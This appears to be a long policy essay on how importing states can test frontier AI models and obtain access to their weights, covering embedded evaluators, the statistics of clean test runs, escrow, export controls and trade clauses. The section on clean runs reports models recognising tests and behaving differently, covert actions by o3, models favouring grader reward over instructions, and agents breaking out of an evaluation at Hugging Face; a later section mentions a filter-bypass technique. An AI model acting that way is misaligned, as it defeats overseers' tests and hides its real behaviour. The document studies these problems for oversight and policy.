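OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed subject. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine their own training or the company's controls. Transluce's *Announcing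 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it falls short, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the programme. Both the criticism and the praise seem right. Assessors can examine a set of tests in six weeks, but they can hardly learn how a company behaves when a release is late.

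The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors made them public. Such a delay is normal practice in computer security when criminals could use the flaw. But without a firm deadline, it could also keep a finding from the public until customers depend on the model.

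A report can still be useful with redactions. After METR published its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some background to an interim report. Sato said that none of these removals changed the conclusions, and that such a review was reasonable because METR did not intend the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Readers have to trust METR on this, but that is better than having to trust the company that sells the model. Apollo got OpenAI to agree to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should learn what Apollo could not examine.

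None of the embedded evaluators works for an importing state. A ministry in Brasília can read what they publish, but it cannot choose their questions or see the redacted passages. It could ask for both as a condition of a large public contract. Asking for only the unredacted reports would take the state less work, since the evaluations are already done. The state could promise the same secrecy as the evaluators.

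The companies' arrangements may also leave governments with fewer testers to choose from. Before appointing outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify them, but four of the best-qualified organisations now have one with OpenAI.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Suppose a tester lets a model work 3,000 times inside a sealed copy of a hospital network, and it never tries to get out. Let p be the chance of an escape attempt on any one run, and n the number of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no attempts at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that the clean record still leaves plausible, the tester sets that chance at 5%:

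(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With 3,000 clean runs, p is 0.1% at 95% confidence, the same limit that applied to a developer's own 3,000 clean tests. At any higher rate, all 3,000 runs would be clean less than 5% of the time. To support a rate below one in a million, the tester would need 3 million clean runs.

This works only if the runs are independent. If the tester wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one 30 times, and the model nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario, the evidence is closer to 100 runs than 3,000. The limit would then be about 3%.

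The runs also have to resemble real use, and a model that recognises a test breaks this condition. Say the model recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the remaining runs reveal anything, so the limit becomes:

p ≈ 3 ÷ ((1 − r) × n)

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, 3,000 clean runs count as only 300, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises them all, the clean record is no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The tester does not know what share the model recognises. Raw reasoning traces help, because the tester can discard runs in which the model wrote that it was probably being tested. But a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

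Researchers have good evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI tried training meant to stop models from acting covertly against instructions, and the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. However, the models often wrote that they might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness made covert behaviour rarer. Some of the fall may therefore reflect better recognition of tests, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4%.

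More recent evidence shows that recognising a test can make a model behave worse as well as better, so a tester cannot correct for it by simply adding a safety margin. In November 2026 Apollo Research summarised further joint work in which, as reinforcement learning continued, models increasingly favoured what a grader would reward over what users or OpenAI's leadership had asked for. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their evaluation was scored. They knew they were in an evaluation and broke out partly because of it.

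Testers can make their scenarios look more like ordinary work, or study records of what the model did for real users. The records are more convincing, but testers need the developer's data to use them. Even the UK institute, the best-staffed state evaluator, is cautious about the results. In a letter that the British prime minister quoted in November, it wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute saw no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

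### Who can do the testing

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count institutes like the British one in ten other countries, including France and Japan. With the EU's AI Office, there are about a dozen such public bodies, some very new, and most importing states have none.

Testers have a lighter caseload than the old registries did. Thirty models in two years is about one every 24 days, while Mexico's officials ruled on about ten contracts a day. But testing each model requires people who understand cyberattacks, biology, statistics and the inner workings of neural networks, and one engineer seldom knows all four.

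METR, a private evaluator, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months for a range of projects. A state could do useful work with much less. Assuming 25 specialists at $200,000 each and $3 million for computing, an institute would cost $8 million a year. Brazil could afford this more easily than Bolivia, but both might find hiring harder than funding. The UK institute attracts top people with salaries below the private sector's, but it can offer them early access to the newest models, which a new institute in La Paz could not.

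States that cannot afford a testing team could rely on someone else's results. Governments do this for other goods through mutual recognition, agreeing to accept each other's tests instead of repeating them. This suits AI in one respect, because a developer usually serves the same weights everywhere. If testers in London find that a model can break into a common type of server, the finding also holds in Lima. That makes it a much better guide for other countries than a price registered in Colombia was for Ecuador.

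Other findings apply less well abroad. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Quechua, and a British tester has little reason to check. Developers may also run different filters in different countries. Results go out of date when the developer changes the model, so an agreement would have to identify the exact version and the safeguards in place.

The importing state also needs some way to judge the work. The UK institute has published its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes already use, including the American one. A second team with the same software and questions can repeat part of a test and check the result. Governments have made less progress on methods. Hurel and colleagues note that governments discuss their methods with one another but do not always share them. As of May 2026, when Hurel and colleagues wrote, there was no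 international standard for outside access.

Secrecy is probably the largest obstacle to sharing test results. Experts the EU appoints must keep developers' secrets, and the UK institute would risk its access if it passed on findings that a company had shown it in confidence. A state that wants to use another state's results should get the developer's consent in advance, for instance by making consent a condition of a purchase.

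No one needs permission to test open-weight models. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A small state could run such tests itself to get a rough idea of what closed models could do half a year before, but it would learn nothing about the filters around those models.

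For deeper tests, a shared evaluator looks better than separate national ones. If ten states each hire five testers, each team will have gaps in biology or cybersecurity, and developers will get ten requests from people they do not know. One team of 50 could cover every subject and build a record of keeping secrets. Each government could still decide what to do about the findings, so governments would not have to agree on how much risk to accept. The Andean countries never had such a body, only separate national agencies.

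A shared team would bring its own problems. Members would argue over which model to test first, and the host country might pressure the staff if a finding embarrassed a company investing there. States would also still need a few people at home who could tell a careful evaluation from a careless one and test the model in local languages on local tasks. Ziosi and her co-authors see a need for a stronger evaluation system even in California, where most of the leading developers are based.

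### Developers' objections

Developers' most serious objection is security. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone soon posted the full weights on a file-sharing network. The evaluator METR also reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed METR's systems, but METR believes they got no sensitive information.

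The risk of a leak grows with the number of testers. If eleven national institutes each had an independent 2% chance a year of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak in a given year would be about 20% (1 − 0.98¹¹). The 2% is invented, but the growing risk is a reason a developer might accept one tester and refuse the eleventh. It is also another argument for a shared evaluator.

Much of the answer is to give testers only the access their question requires. Hurel and colleagues rated the risks of each kind of access and judged permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous. They rated ordinary queries among the least risky overall, but still high-risk for helping someone find ways around the safeguards. When testers need the internals, they can work on the developer's own machines, using passwords that expire automatically and without being able to copy files off them.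 The developer keeps the weights and can watch the testers work.

Delay is a fair objection to requiring approval before release, but neither the EU nor Britain does so. Developers can shorten the wait by letting testers in before the model is finished. Apollo's four months at OpenAI run alongside training, so they need not delay release. The delay is longest when testers see only the finished model, an arrangement the developers chose. Rushed testing is also a problem, because a team with five days may report that it found no dangerous ability when it had no time to look.

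Developers also object to having their models put through the same test many times. If a dozen institutes run the same published questions on the same version of a model, eleven have probably wasted their effort, which mutual recognition of results would avoid. A second test is more useful if it uses a different method. If each of two independent teams has a 60% chance of finding a given flaw, together they have an 84% chance. States could divide the work by method and share the results widely, while limiting the questions to a few people, because a question that circulates among a dozen governments may end up in the next model's training data.

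## Demanding model weights

When a government asks for "access to the weights" of a frontier model, it may mean an afternoon at a supervised terminal in San Francisco or a permanent copy on its own disks. The main difference is who controls the decryption key. Developers can encrypt the weights so that a stolen disk is useless without the key. A computer must decrypt the weights before it can run the model, so whoever controls the key decides where the model runs and when it stops.

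| Form of access | Who holds the keys | What the importing state gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection at the developer's site | The developer | Its experts can study the model's internals and check the developer's claims | The developer sets the conditions and can end the visit |
| Testing in a sealed environment | The developer or a neutral operator | Its experts can run secret tests | The tests may not resemble ordinary use |
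| Hosting in the country | The developer | Sensitive data stays at home | The developer can switch the model off from abroad |
| Escrow | A third party, or several parties together | A fallback if the supplier leaves | The parties dispute the release, or the file is out of date |
| Outright transfer | The importing state | It can run the model without permission | Someone steals or misuses the copy, and nobody can take it back |

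No government appears to have publicly demanded a copy of a frontier developer's weights as a condition of entering its market. The EU's rules for evaluating models come closest because they let the Commission request access to the weights, but the Commission has mostly wanted to use the models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a spokesman said the Commission looked forward to more intensive talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. ORF Middle East, a think tank, wrote that foreign institutions could not compel a private American company to provide Mythos, even if their regulators thought their financial systems needed it.

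### From a supervised terminal to a vault

During an inspection, the state's experts work on the developer's machines. Hurel and colleagues separate permission to read a model's internals from permission to change them. If experts need to change the weights, the developer can give them a temporary copy and delete it afterwards, so even then no copy has to leave the building.

Testing in a sealed environment prevents the developer from training its next model on the government's questions and the testers from copying the weights. The developer supplies the encrypted weights, the government supplies its test questions, and a computer with no outside connection runs the tests. Only results that both sides have agreed to release leave the computer. But an agent that normally searches the internet has to use a simulated one, and the model may detect the simulation. If the developer's filters run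 on separate servers, the tests also leave them out, so the testers evaluate something slightly different from the product that people use.

Hosting a model in the country mostly helps privacy, because patient records or tax files need not go abroad. It gives the state less control than it might seem to. Some AI chips can keep the weights hidden even from the data centre's own staff, so officials who seized the machines would have only an encrypted file. Brinsa (2026), in *Buying a Data Center Doesn't Make You Sovereign*, proposes a good test of independence, which is to ask what still runs after a foreign supplier refuses to continue.

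Local hosting can also involve a second government. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through apps, websites or programming interfaces. A Chinese company might therefore need Beijing's permission to install such a model in Lima, but not to serve customers there from Shenzhen.

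Software buyers have long used escrow, in which a neutral company keeps a supplier's source code and gives it to the buyer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. A government could ask a frontier developer to deposit its weights on similar terms. The escrow company would release them if, for example, the developer closed the country's accounts for 30 days.

The contract would need more detail than that. Developers replace their models every few months, so they would have to deposit each new version and the software that runs it. The escrow company should run the deposited model once a year to check that it works. Someone must also decide whether the agreed event has happened, and the parties are most likely to disagree about this when they have stopped trusting each other. A developer that closed accounts because of a security threat would argue that the contract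 did not cover that kind of closure.

The escrow company is also a new target for thieves. The parties could split the key among the developer, the government and the escrow company, so that any two of them can unlock the file. If thieves had an independent 5% chance each year of stealing any one share, their chance of getting at least two would be:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The government and the escrow company could then open the file even if the developer refused. They could also open it without good cause, so the developer would have to trust the escrow company. The exporting state might forbid the release in any case, since the US Commerce Department now asserts that giving someone abroad access to a model is an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

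### How weights differ from a licensed formula

The Lima paint maker with a foreign formula still needed a factory, raw materials and chemists before it could sell any paint. A file of weights is already a working product, and a ministry with enough chips and a few good engineers could have the model answering questions within days. A thief with the same resources could do this too, because a copy works exactly as well as the original.

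Nobody can reverse a transfer of weights either. INPI held that a buyer acquires know-how for good, a doctrine that licensors resisted in the 1970s. For weights, it would be fairly accurate whatever the contract said. A government could promise to delete its copy after five years, but it could not prove that no official had kept another.

The paint formula might earn money for decades, but model weights become outdated within months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compares public models on an index that puts old and new ones on a common scale. When the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, its score matched that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, then 64 days old. A government that had obtained Claude's weights on the day of its release would have had about nine weeks before a free download matched them. Claude may be better at things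 this one index does not measure, but nine weeks is short compared with the time it takes to negotiate a treaty.

Running the model is expensive. Kimi K3, the previous version, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes. Holding them would take 28 AI chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, with no room left for the text the model is working on. Engineers can shrink each weight to half a byte, with some loss of quality, which reduces the number of chips to seven. One set of chips can serve many people at once, but a national health service would need many sets.

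The ministry's engineers would not learn how to train a successor from the weights. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration was more worried about this in 2024. Its *Geopolitical Considerations* warned that foreign developers could learn about design and training techniques from open models, and cited laboratories that had built on Meta's Llama 2. But Meta had also published a long paper on how it trained Llama 2. A government with only the weights would see the network's design, but not the data or the many failed experiments behind it.

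### What inspectors found in source code

For more than twenty years, governments have asked foreign companies to show them source code, the instructions that programmers write. In 2003 Microsoft began letting governments read the Windows code, and it later opened centres for this in cities including Brussels, Singapore and Beijing. Visitors read the code on Microsoft's terms and under secrecy agreements. Little is public about what they found, so the centres are better evidence that a company can show its code without giving it away than that reading it made anyone safer.

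Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened a similar centre in Zurich in 2018, after the US government had ordered federal agencies to remove the company's products. In 2024 the US Commerce Department still banned it from selling to Americans, mainly because the Russian government could give the company orders. Inspecting Kaspersky's current code could not rule out that risk, since the company could change the code in a later update.

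Britain's arrangement was more demanding. From 2010 the Chinese company Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury that examined the company's equipment sold to British telephone networks. The centre's staff had British security clearance, and from 2014 a board led by a senior British security official reported on its work. In 2019 the board reported serious defects in Huawei's engineering and said it could give only limited assurance that the risks were manageable. In one product the inspectors had found 70 full copies of a common encryption library, in four different versions. British officials blamed bad engineering and did not think the Chinese state had planted the defects.

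The inspectors also had trouble confirming that the code they read was the code running in British networks, because Huawei could not reliably build the same software twice. The centre did its job, but American sanctions in 2020 made much of its work irrelevant by cutting Huawei off from many of the chips it used. British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for future equipment, and the government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

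Apple's chief lawyer told the US Congress in 2016 that China had asked for the company's source code within the previous two years and that Apple had refused. In January 2026 Reuters reported that India was considering rules requiring smartphone makers to let Indian laboratories test their source code. The manufacturers' trade association objected, citing secrecy and privacy, and the ministry then denied that it was seeking source code.

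An AI regulator would face the same problem as the inspectors in Banbury. Even if its experts tested one file of weights thoroughly, they would still need to know that the developer serves that file to the public. The developer can give them a digital fingerprint, a short code, computed from the file, that changes if any weight changes. But someone has to check it against the file loaded on the developer's servers, which means going into the data centre or trusting special chips to report accurately what is loaded.

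Weights are also much harder to read than source code. Programmers write code partly so that colleagues can follow it, but researchers can explain only a small part of what a model's weights do. A team could examine all 2.8 trillion numbers in Kimi K3 without recognising a hidden tendency to deceive. Inspectors would therefore use the weights mainly to run better tests, which they could do on someone else's premises.

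### Whether a copy makes anyone safer

With its own copy of the weights, a regulator could test the model without the developer watching, and test it again when researchers invented better methods. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the regulator could still study the exact version involved months later. It could also keep working if the developer stopped cooperating, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly did with Britain's institute for 17 days in September.

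Only the last of these needs the state to hold a copy. A sealed environment keeps the test questions private, and a rule could require developers to preserve every version they release, perhaps for five years, and let testers return to it. A developer could break that rule, but the regulator would know. Escrow could cover a developer that stops cooperating, if refusing testers were one of the events that triggered release of the weights.

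However, each additional holder of the weights increases the risk of theft. Hurel and colleagues list theft, accidental exposure, stolen passwords and access that continues after it is needed among the risks of giving outsiders access. After a transfer, a ministry's staff would have to guard against all of these, probably with less money and experience than the developer. Foreign intelligence services would want the file, so officials would need to monitor it more closely than Australia monitored the inbox that received OpenAI's Medicare warning.

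The ministry could also remove the safeguards. A police force might want a model that does not refuse questions about explosives, and a later government might use the same model against its opponents. While the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer has some chance of noticing such uses. NTIA cites OpenAI's account of helping to disrupt hackers linked to foreign governments who were using ChatGPT, which was possible partly because OpenAI ran the model itself. When people run a model on their own machines, its developer cannot tell what they are doing with it. The importing state would get most of the benefit of a transfer, but its neighbours would share the danger.

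The benefit and the danger of handing over a model's weights both depend on how far the model is ahead of those anyone can download. A copy is most useful to the ministry, and to a thief, on the day of release. Once an open-weight model has caught up, neither has much reason to want it. Delaying the transfer therefore reduces both the risk and the benefit, except for investigators who need an old version to explain an old incident.

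Safety alone is a weak argument for outright transfer of the weights. Governments that want them have a better argument if they admit that they want independence. That wish has become more common since June 2026, when the Trump administration placed an embargo on Anthropic's newest models. According to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, some 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 national AI projects.

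### Cheaper kinds of independence

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three dangers for a country that imports AI. The supplier may keep raising its prices, ration the service when computing power is short, or cut the country off. Having the weights helps with price increases and cutoffs if the country also has the chips to run the model, but it does nothing about a shortage of chips.

Competition between suppliers is a cheaper way to deal with rising prices. A tax office can build its software so that it can switch to another company's model, and a procurement rule can require this from the start. Brookings (2026) recommends a similar approach, "managed interdependence", which includes spreading purchases among suppliers and writing portability into public contracts. Staff still have to test a new model on their own work, but a ministry that has switched once can threaten to do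 it again.

Rationing is harder to deal with. Leicht points out that countries cannot stockpile AI capability as they do oil, because every answer uses computing power when someone asks for it. A government could buy guaranteed shares of capacity at data centres in several countries. If it owns enough chips, it can run whatever model it has.

To prepare for a complete cut-off, Leicht suggests secure domestic computing for the most sensitive work and a fallback model somewhat behind the frontier, perhaps one that several allies maintain together. Leicht, who co-wrote a report on how Washington could promote AI exports to its allies, is more relaxed about depending on American companies than a Venezuelan minister would be, but the fallback makes sense either way. A ministry should test the fallback before needing it, for instance by working for one day a year with the foreign AI service switched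 off.

These measures leave the frontier weights where they are, so they would not satisfy a government that wants the best model to keep running after a break with the United States. Only escrow or a transfer of the weights could offer that, and only for a few months, until a better model came out.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

An open-weight model gives a state most of what it would get from a transfer, without negotiation. Officials can download the model, test it, retrain it on Quechua and run it on local servers in La Paz, and no supplier can switch it off. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an advocacy letter, emphasizes this freedom from a single provider. The point is sound, though Nvidia sells the chips that such customers would need.

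Downloading public weights also adds very little danger, because thieves can already download them. If OpenAI gave Bolivia secret weights, thieves would have another place to look for them.

A country that insists on having the weights has to use a weaker model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The first closed model to score at least 337 had done so 93 days earlier. Since 2024, several leading open-weight models have been roughly two to six months behind closed models at release. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

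The gap in hacking skills is wider, though it has been closing. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months.

These figures may underestimate the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers may have trained on the public questions or on similar ones. Applying that correction to Raschka's 93 days would give a gap of about six months. Laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. A government planning around open-weight models should probably assume it will be half a year behind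 the best public service, and somewhat more for cyber defence.

Half a year hardly matters for drafting letters, summarising case files or answering questions about pensions, but it matters a good deal to people who protect a power grid, since attackers may use the newest models. Open-weight models are already useful to both attackers and defenders. Epoch AI found that one of them, GLM 5.3, could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the agents that broke in last July.

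A state that runs such a model is responsible for its safeguards. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* stresses that users can easily remove the built-in ones, so a ministry should put its own filters around the model and control which employees can change it. The ministry cannot stop strangers from misusing their own copies; only the developer can prevent that, by deciding what to publish. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tying each model's degree of openness to a risk assessment, so that the most dangerous models would stay closed. That would make the world safer but leave importing states with a less capable substitute.

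The supply of open-weight models already depends on a few companies, many of them Chinese. The Centre for Future Generations argues that Europeans who adopt Chinese open-weight models uncritically are trading one dependency for another. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the free models with Huawei's sales of telephone networks. A company gives away the weights and sells cloud services and other products around them, which customers come to rely on. This dependence is a much greater risk for a city that buys the whole package than for a ministry that runs the weights on its own machines.

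Access to future Chinese models is less certain than access to current ones. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to release basic models freely, review frontier ones for security and keep the most sensitive at home. China's draft export rules would exempt technology that is already public, so users in La Paz could keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro. But if its successors stayed in China, the model would soon be a year behind the frontier. The best American alternative in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so a state that chose it over the Chinese model would be almost three months further behind.

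A frontier model released from escrow would need chips, electricity and engineers to keep it running, just as a free model does. A government can find out cheaply whether it has these by downloading an open-weight model and trying to serve one ministry with it for a year. If that fails, the government would have little use for a frontier model's weights.

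## The exporting state's veto and the rules of trade

A frontier developer could accept every term an importing state proposed and still break the agreement, because its own government can order it to. In 2026 the United States cut foreigners off from two commercial models, and it later asked developers to withhold unreleased models from British officials. American trade agreements also limit what some importing states may demand.

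### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no compulsory licence. But RUSI noted that nobody outside the American system can see the threshold for covered models, whereas the EU requests access under published law.

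A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong filters and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer filters and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign staff in the United States, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

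Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software flaws despite its filters and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including Moonshot's Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners very little they could not get elsewhere.

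The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company that a particular export needs a licence without first publishing a rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why this letter surprised lawyers. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had advised that letting a customer use software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The letter also relied on rules about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied equally to civilian users elsewhere, such as an accountant in Toronto. A customer with employees in Canada sued. The department has since withdrawn the letter, so the court may never decide the question.

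The order also affected firms that had no account with Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that sales platforms and programming tools may call a model in the background, sometimes switching to the newest version automatically. A bank in Lima could have lost part of a service without knowing it depended on Fable.

Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials expected any relaxation to apply to the whole world, which is more or less what happened. On 26 June a second letter let selected partners use Mythos again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government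 standoff* (Bove, 2026) counted more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on both models, and users worldwide regained access to Fable the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington over access to Mythos for its foreign partners.

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious ways around the filters, and reserved computing power for government tests. Some of this continued earlier work, so the order was not responsible for all of it. Still, Washington had done roughly what Colombia's royalty committee did. It withheld something the company needed, in this case its customers, and the company became more forthcoming.

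Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but, by its own account, also stopped a larger number of harmless programming requests. Foreign users got this stricter product too, including programmers in Bogotá, although Colombia had no part in the talks.

### Requests in place of orders

On 25 June, while Fable was still off, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported that officials had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios called it the first such request before a launch. OpenAI began a limited preview the next day and described it as a short-term step. No law required OpenAI to limit the release, but it had just seen a competitor lose all its customers for a product overnight.

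According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, a programme called Gold Eagle has since turned the June order's voluntary request into something closer to a requirement. The news came on the day Moonshot released Kimi K3, and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules". GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* reported that officials planned to review only closed models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

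Delaying a model's release for review has a downside for foreign customers. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was about 93 days behind the best closed one in Raschka's comparison. If officials delayed a closed model's release by 30 days, about a third of that lead would be gone before foreign customers could use the model. Earlier testing would shorten the delay, so 30 days is closer to a worst case under the June order.

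### Britain's testers

In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop giving unreleased models to Britain's AI Security Institute so that American officials could test them first. Stan quoted its explanation as "because they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, gives a more practical reason, that officials wanted to be sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) adds that Trump had objected to "globalist" organisations interfering with American models, and that the companies raised no objection.

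It is unclear how much of the refusal was due to Washington. Kommersant reports that Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1 after the request. But Kelly reported on 25 September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, which suggests that the first refusal came before the request. A company that finds outside testing inconvenient might welcome such a request, and the institute would be denied access either way.

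On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed itself and that developers could again share models with the institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) linked this to a softer American attitude to international safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The public learned of both the request and the reversal through the press, so Britain has no published rule to cite if the administration changes its mind again.

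A law like the EU's, which allows officials to demand access, would not have solved Britain's problem, because the developers would have had a legal duty in London that conflicted with a strong request from Washington. But it would have made them choose openly between the two.

### What American export law covers now

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which included a licence requirement for exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office decided a year later that this announcement was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have sent to Congress. Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, so the control on model weights had been law for some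 18 months without being applied.

The Commerce Department repealed most of it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the special export category for model weights among the repealed parts. Since then, no American rule has imposed a worldwide licence requirement specifically on model weights. Sanctions on countries such as Cuba still apply, and the department can still send another letter. For most importing states, the law is therefore permissive on paper but may change overnight.

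In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because it thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file reports. An American cloud company in São Paulo can therefore import chips that a Brazilian competitor needs a licence to buy. A Brazilian ministry that obtained a frontier model's weights might need a US licence for the chips to run them.

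The rule also requires a licence for chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is the equivalent of about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. A ministry that runs a Chinese open-weight model for its own staff should fall outside the rule, since it serves no Chinese company. A Brazilian data centre that rented a thousand H100s to Moonshot for serving Brazilian customers would probably fall under it. The bureau has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips.

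The United States still wants to sell AI abroad. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) calls for countries everywhere to adopt American AI technology, standards and governance models. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) reconciles this goal with the restrictions by predicting that most countries would get good models freely, while selected partners would get the best ones on terms that Washington could revoke. The forecast is based on only a few months of events, but the June list of Mythos users, all of them American, fits it.

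### Source-code clauses

Many recent trade agreements forbid governments from demanding the source code of imported software. Software companies wanted these clauses because they feared that officials, especially in China, would pass their code to local competitors. The lawyers who drafted the early clauses had ordinary programs in mind, and an AI model is only partly an ordinary program.

The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, has one of the broadest bans on requiring companies to share source code. Article 19.16 forbids a member to require "transfer of, or access to, a source code", or an "algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition for importing, selling or using software that someone in another member country owns. A second paragraph lets a regulator or court require a company to hand over the code for "a specific investigation,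 inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks.

Under this clause Mexico could ask a developer for risk assessments, test results and incident reports, because none of these is source code. It could also require the developer to let Mexican testers query a model or read its reasoning. If an AI agent broke into a Mexican hospital, the regulator could demand the code of the agent's control software as part of its investigation. But it could not require every developer to file such code before selling in Mexico.

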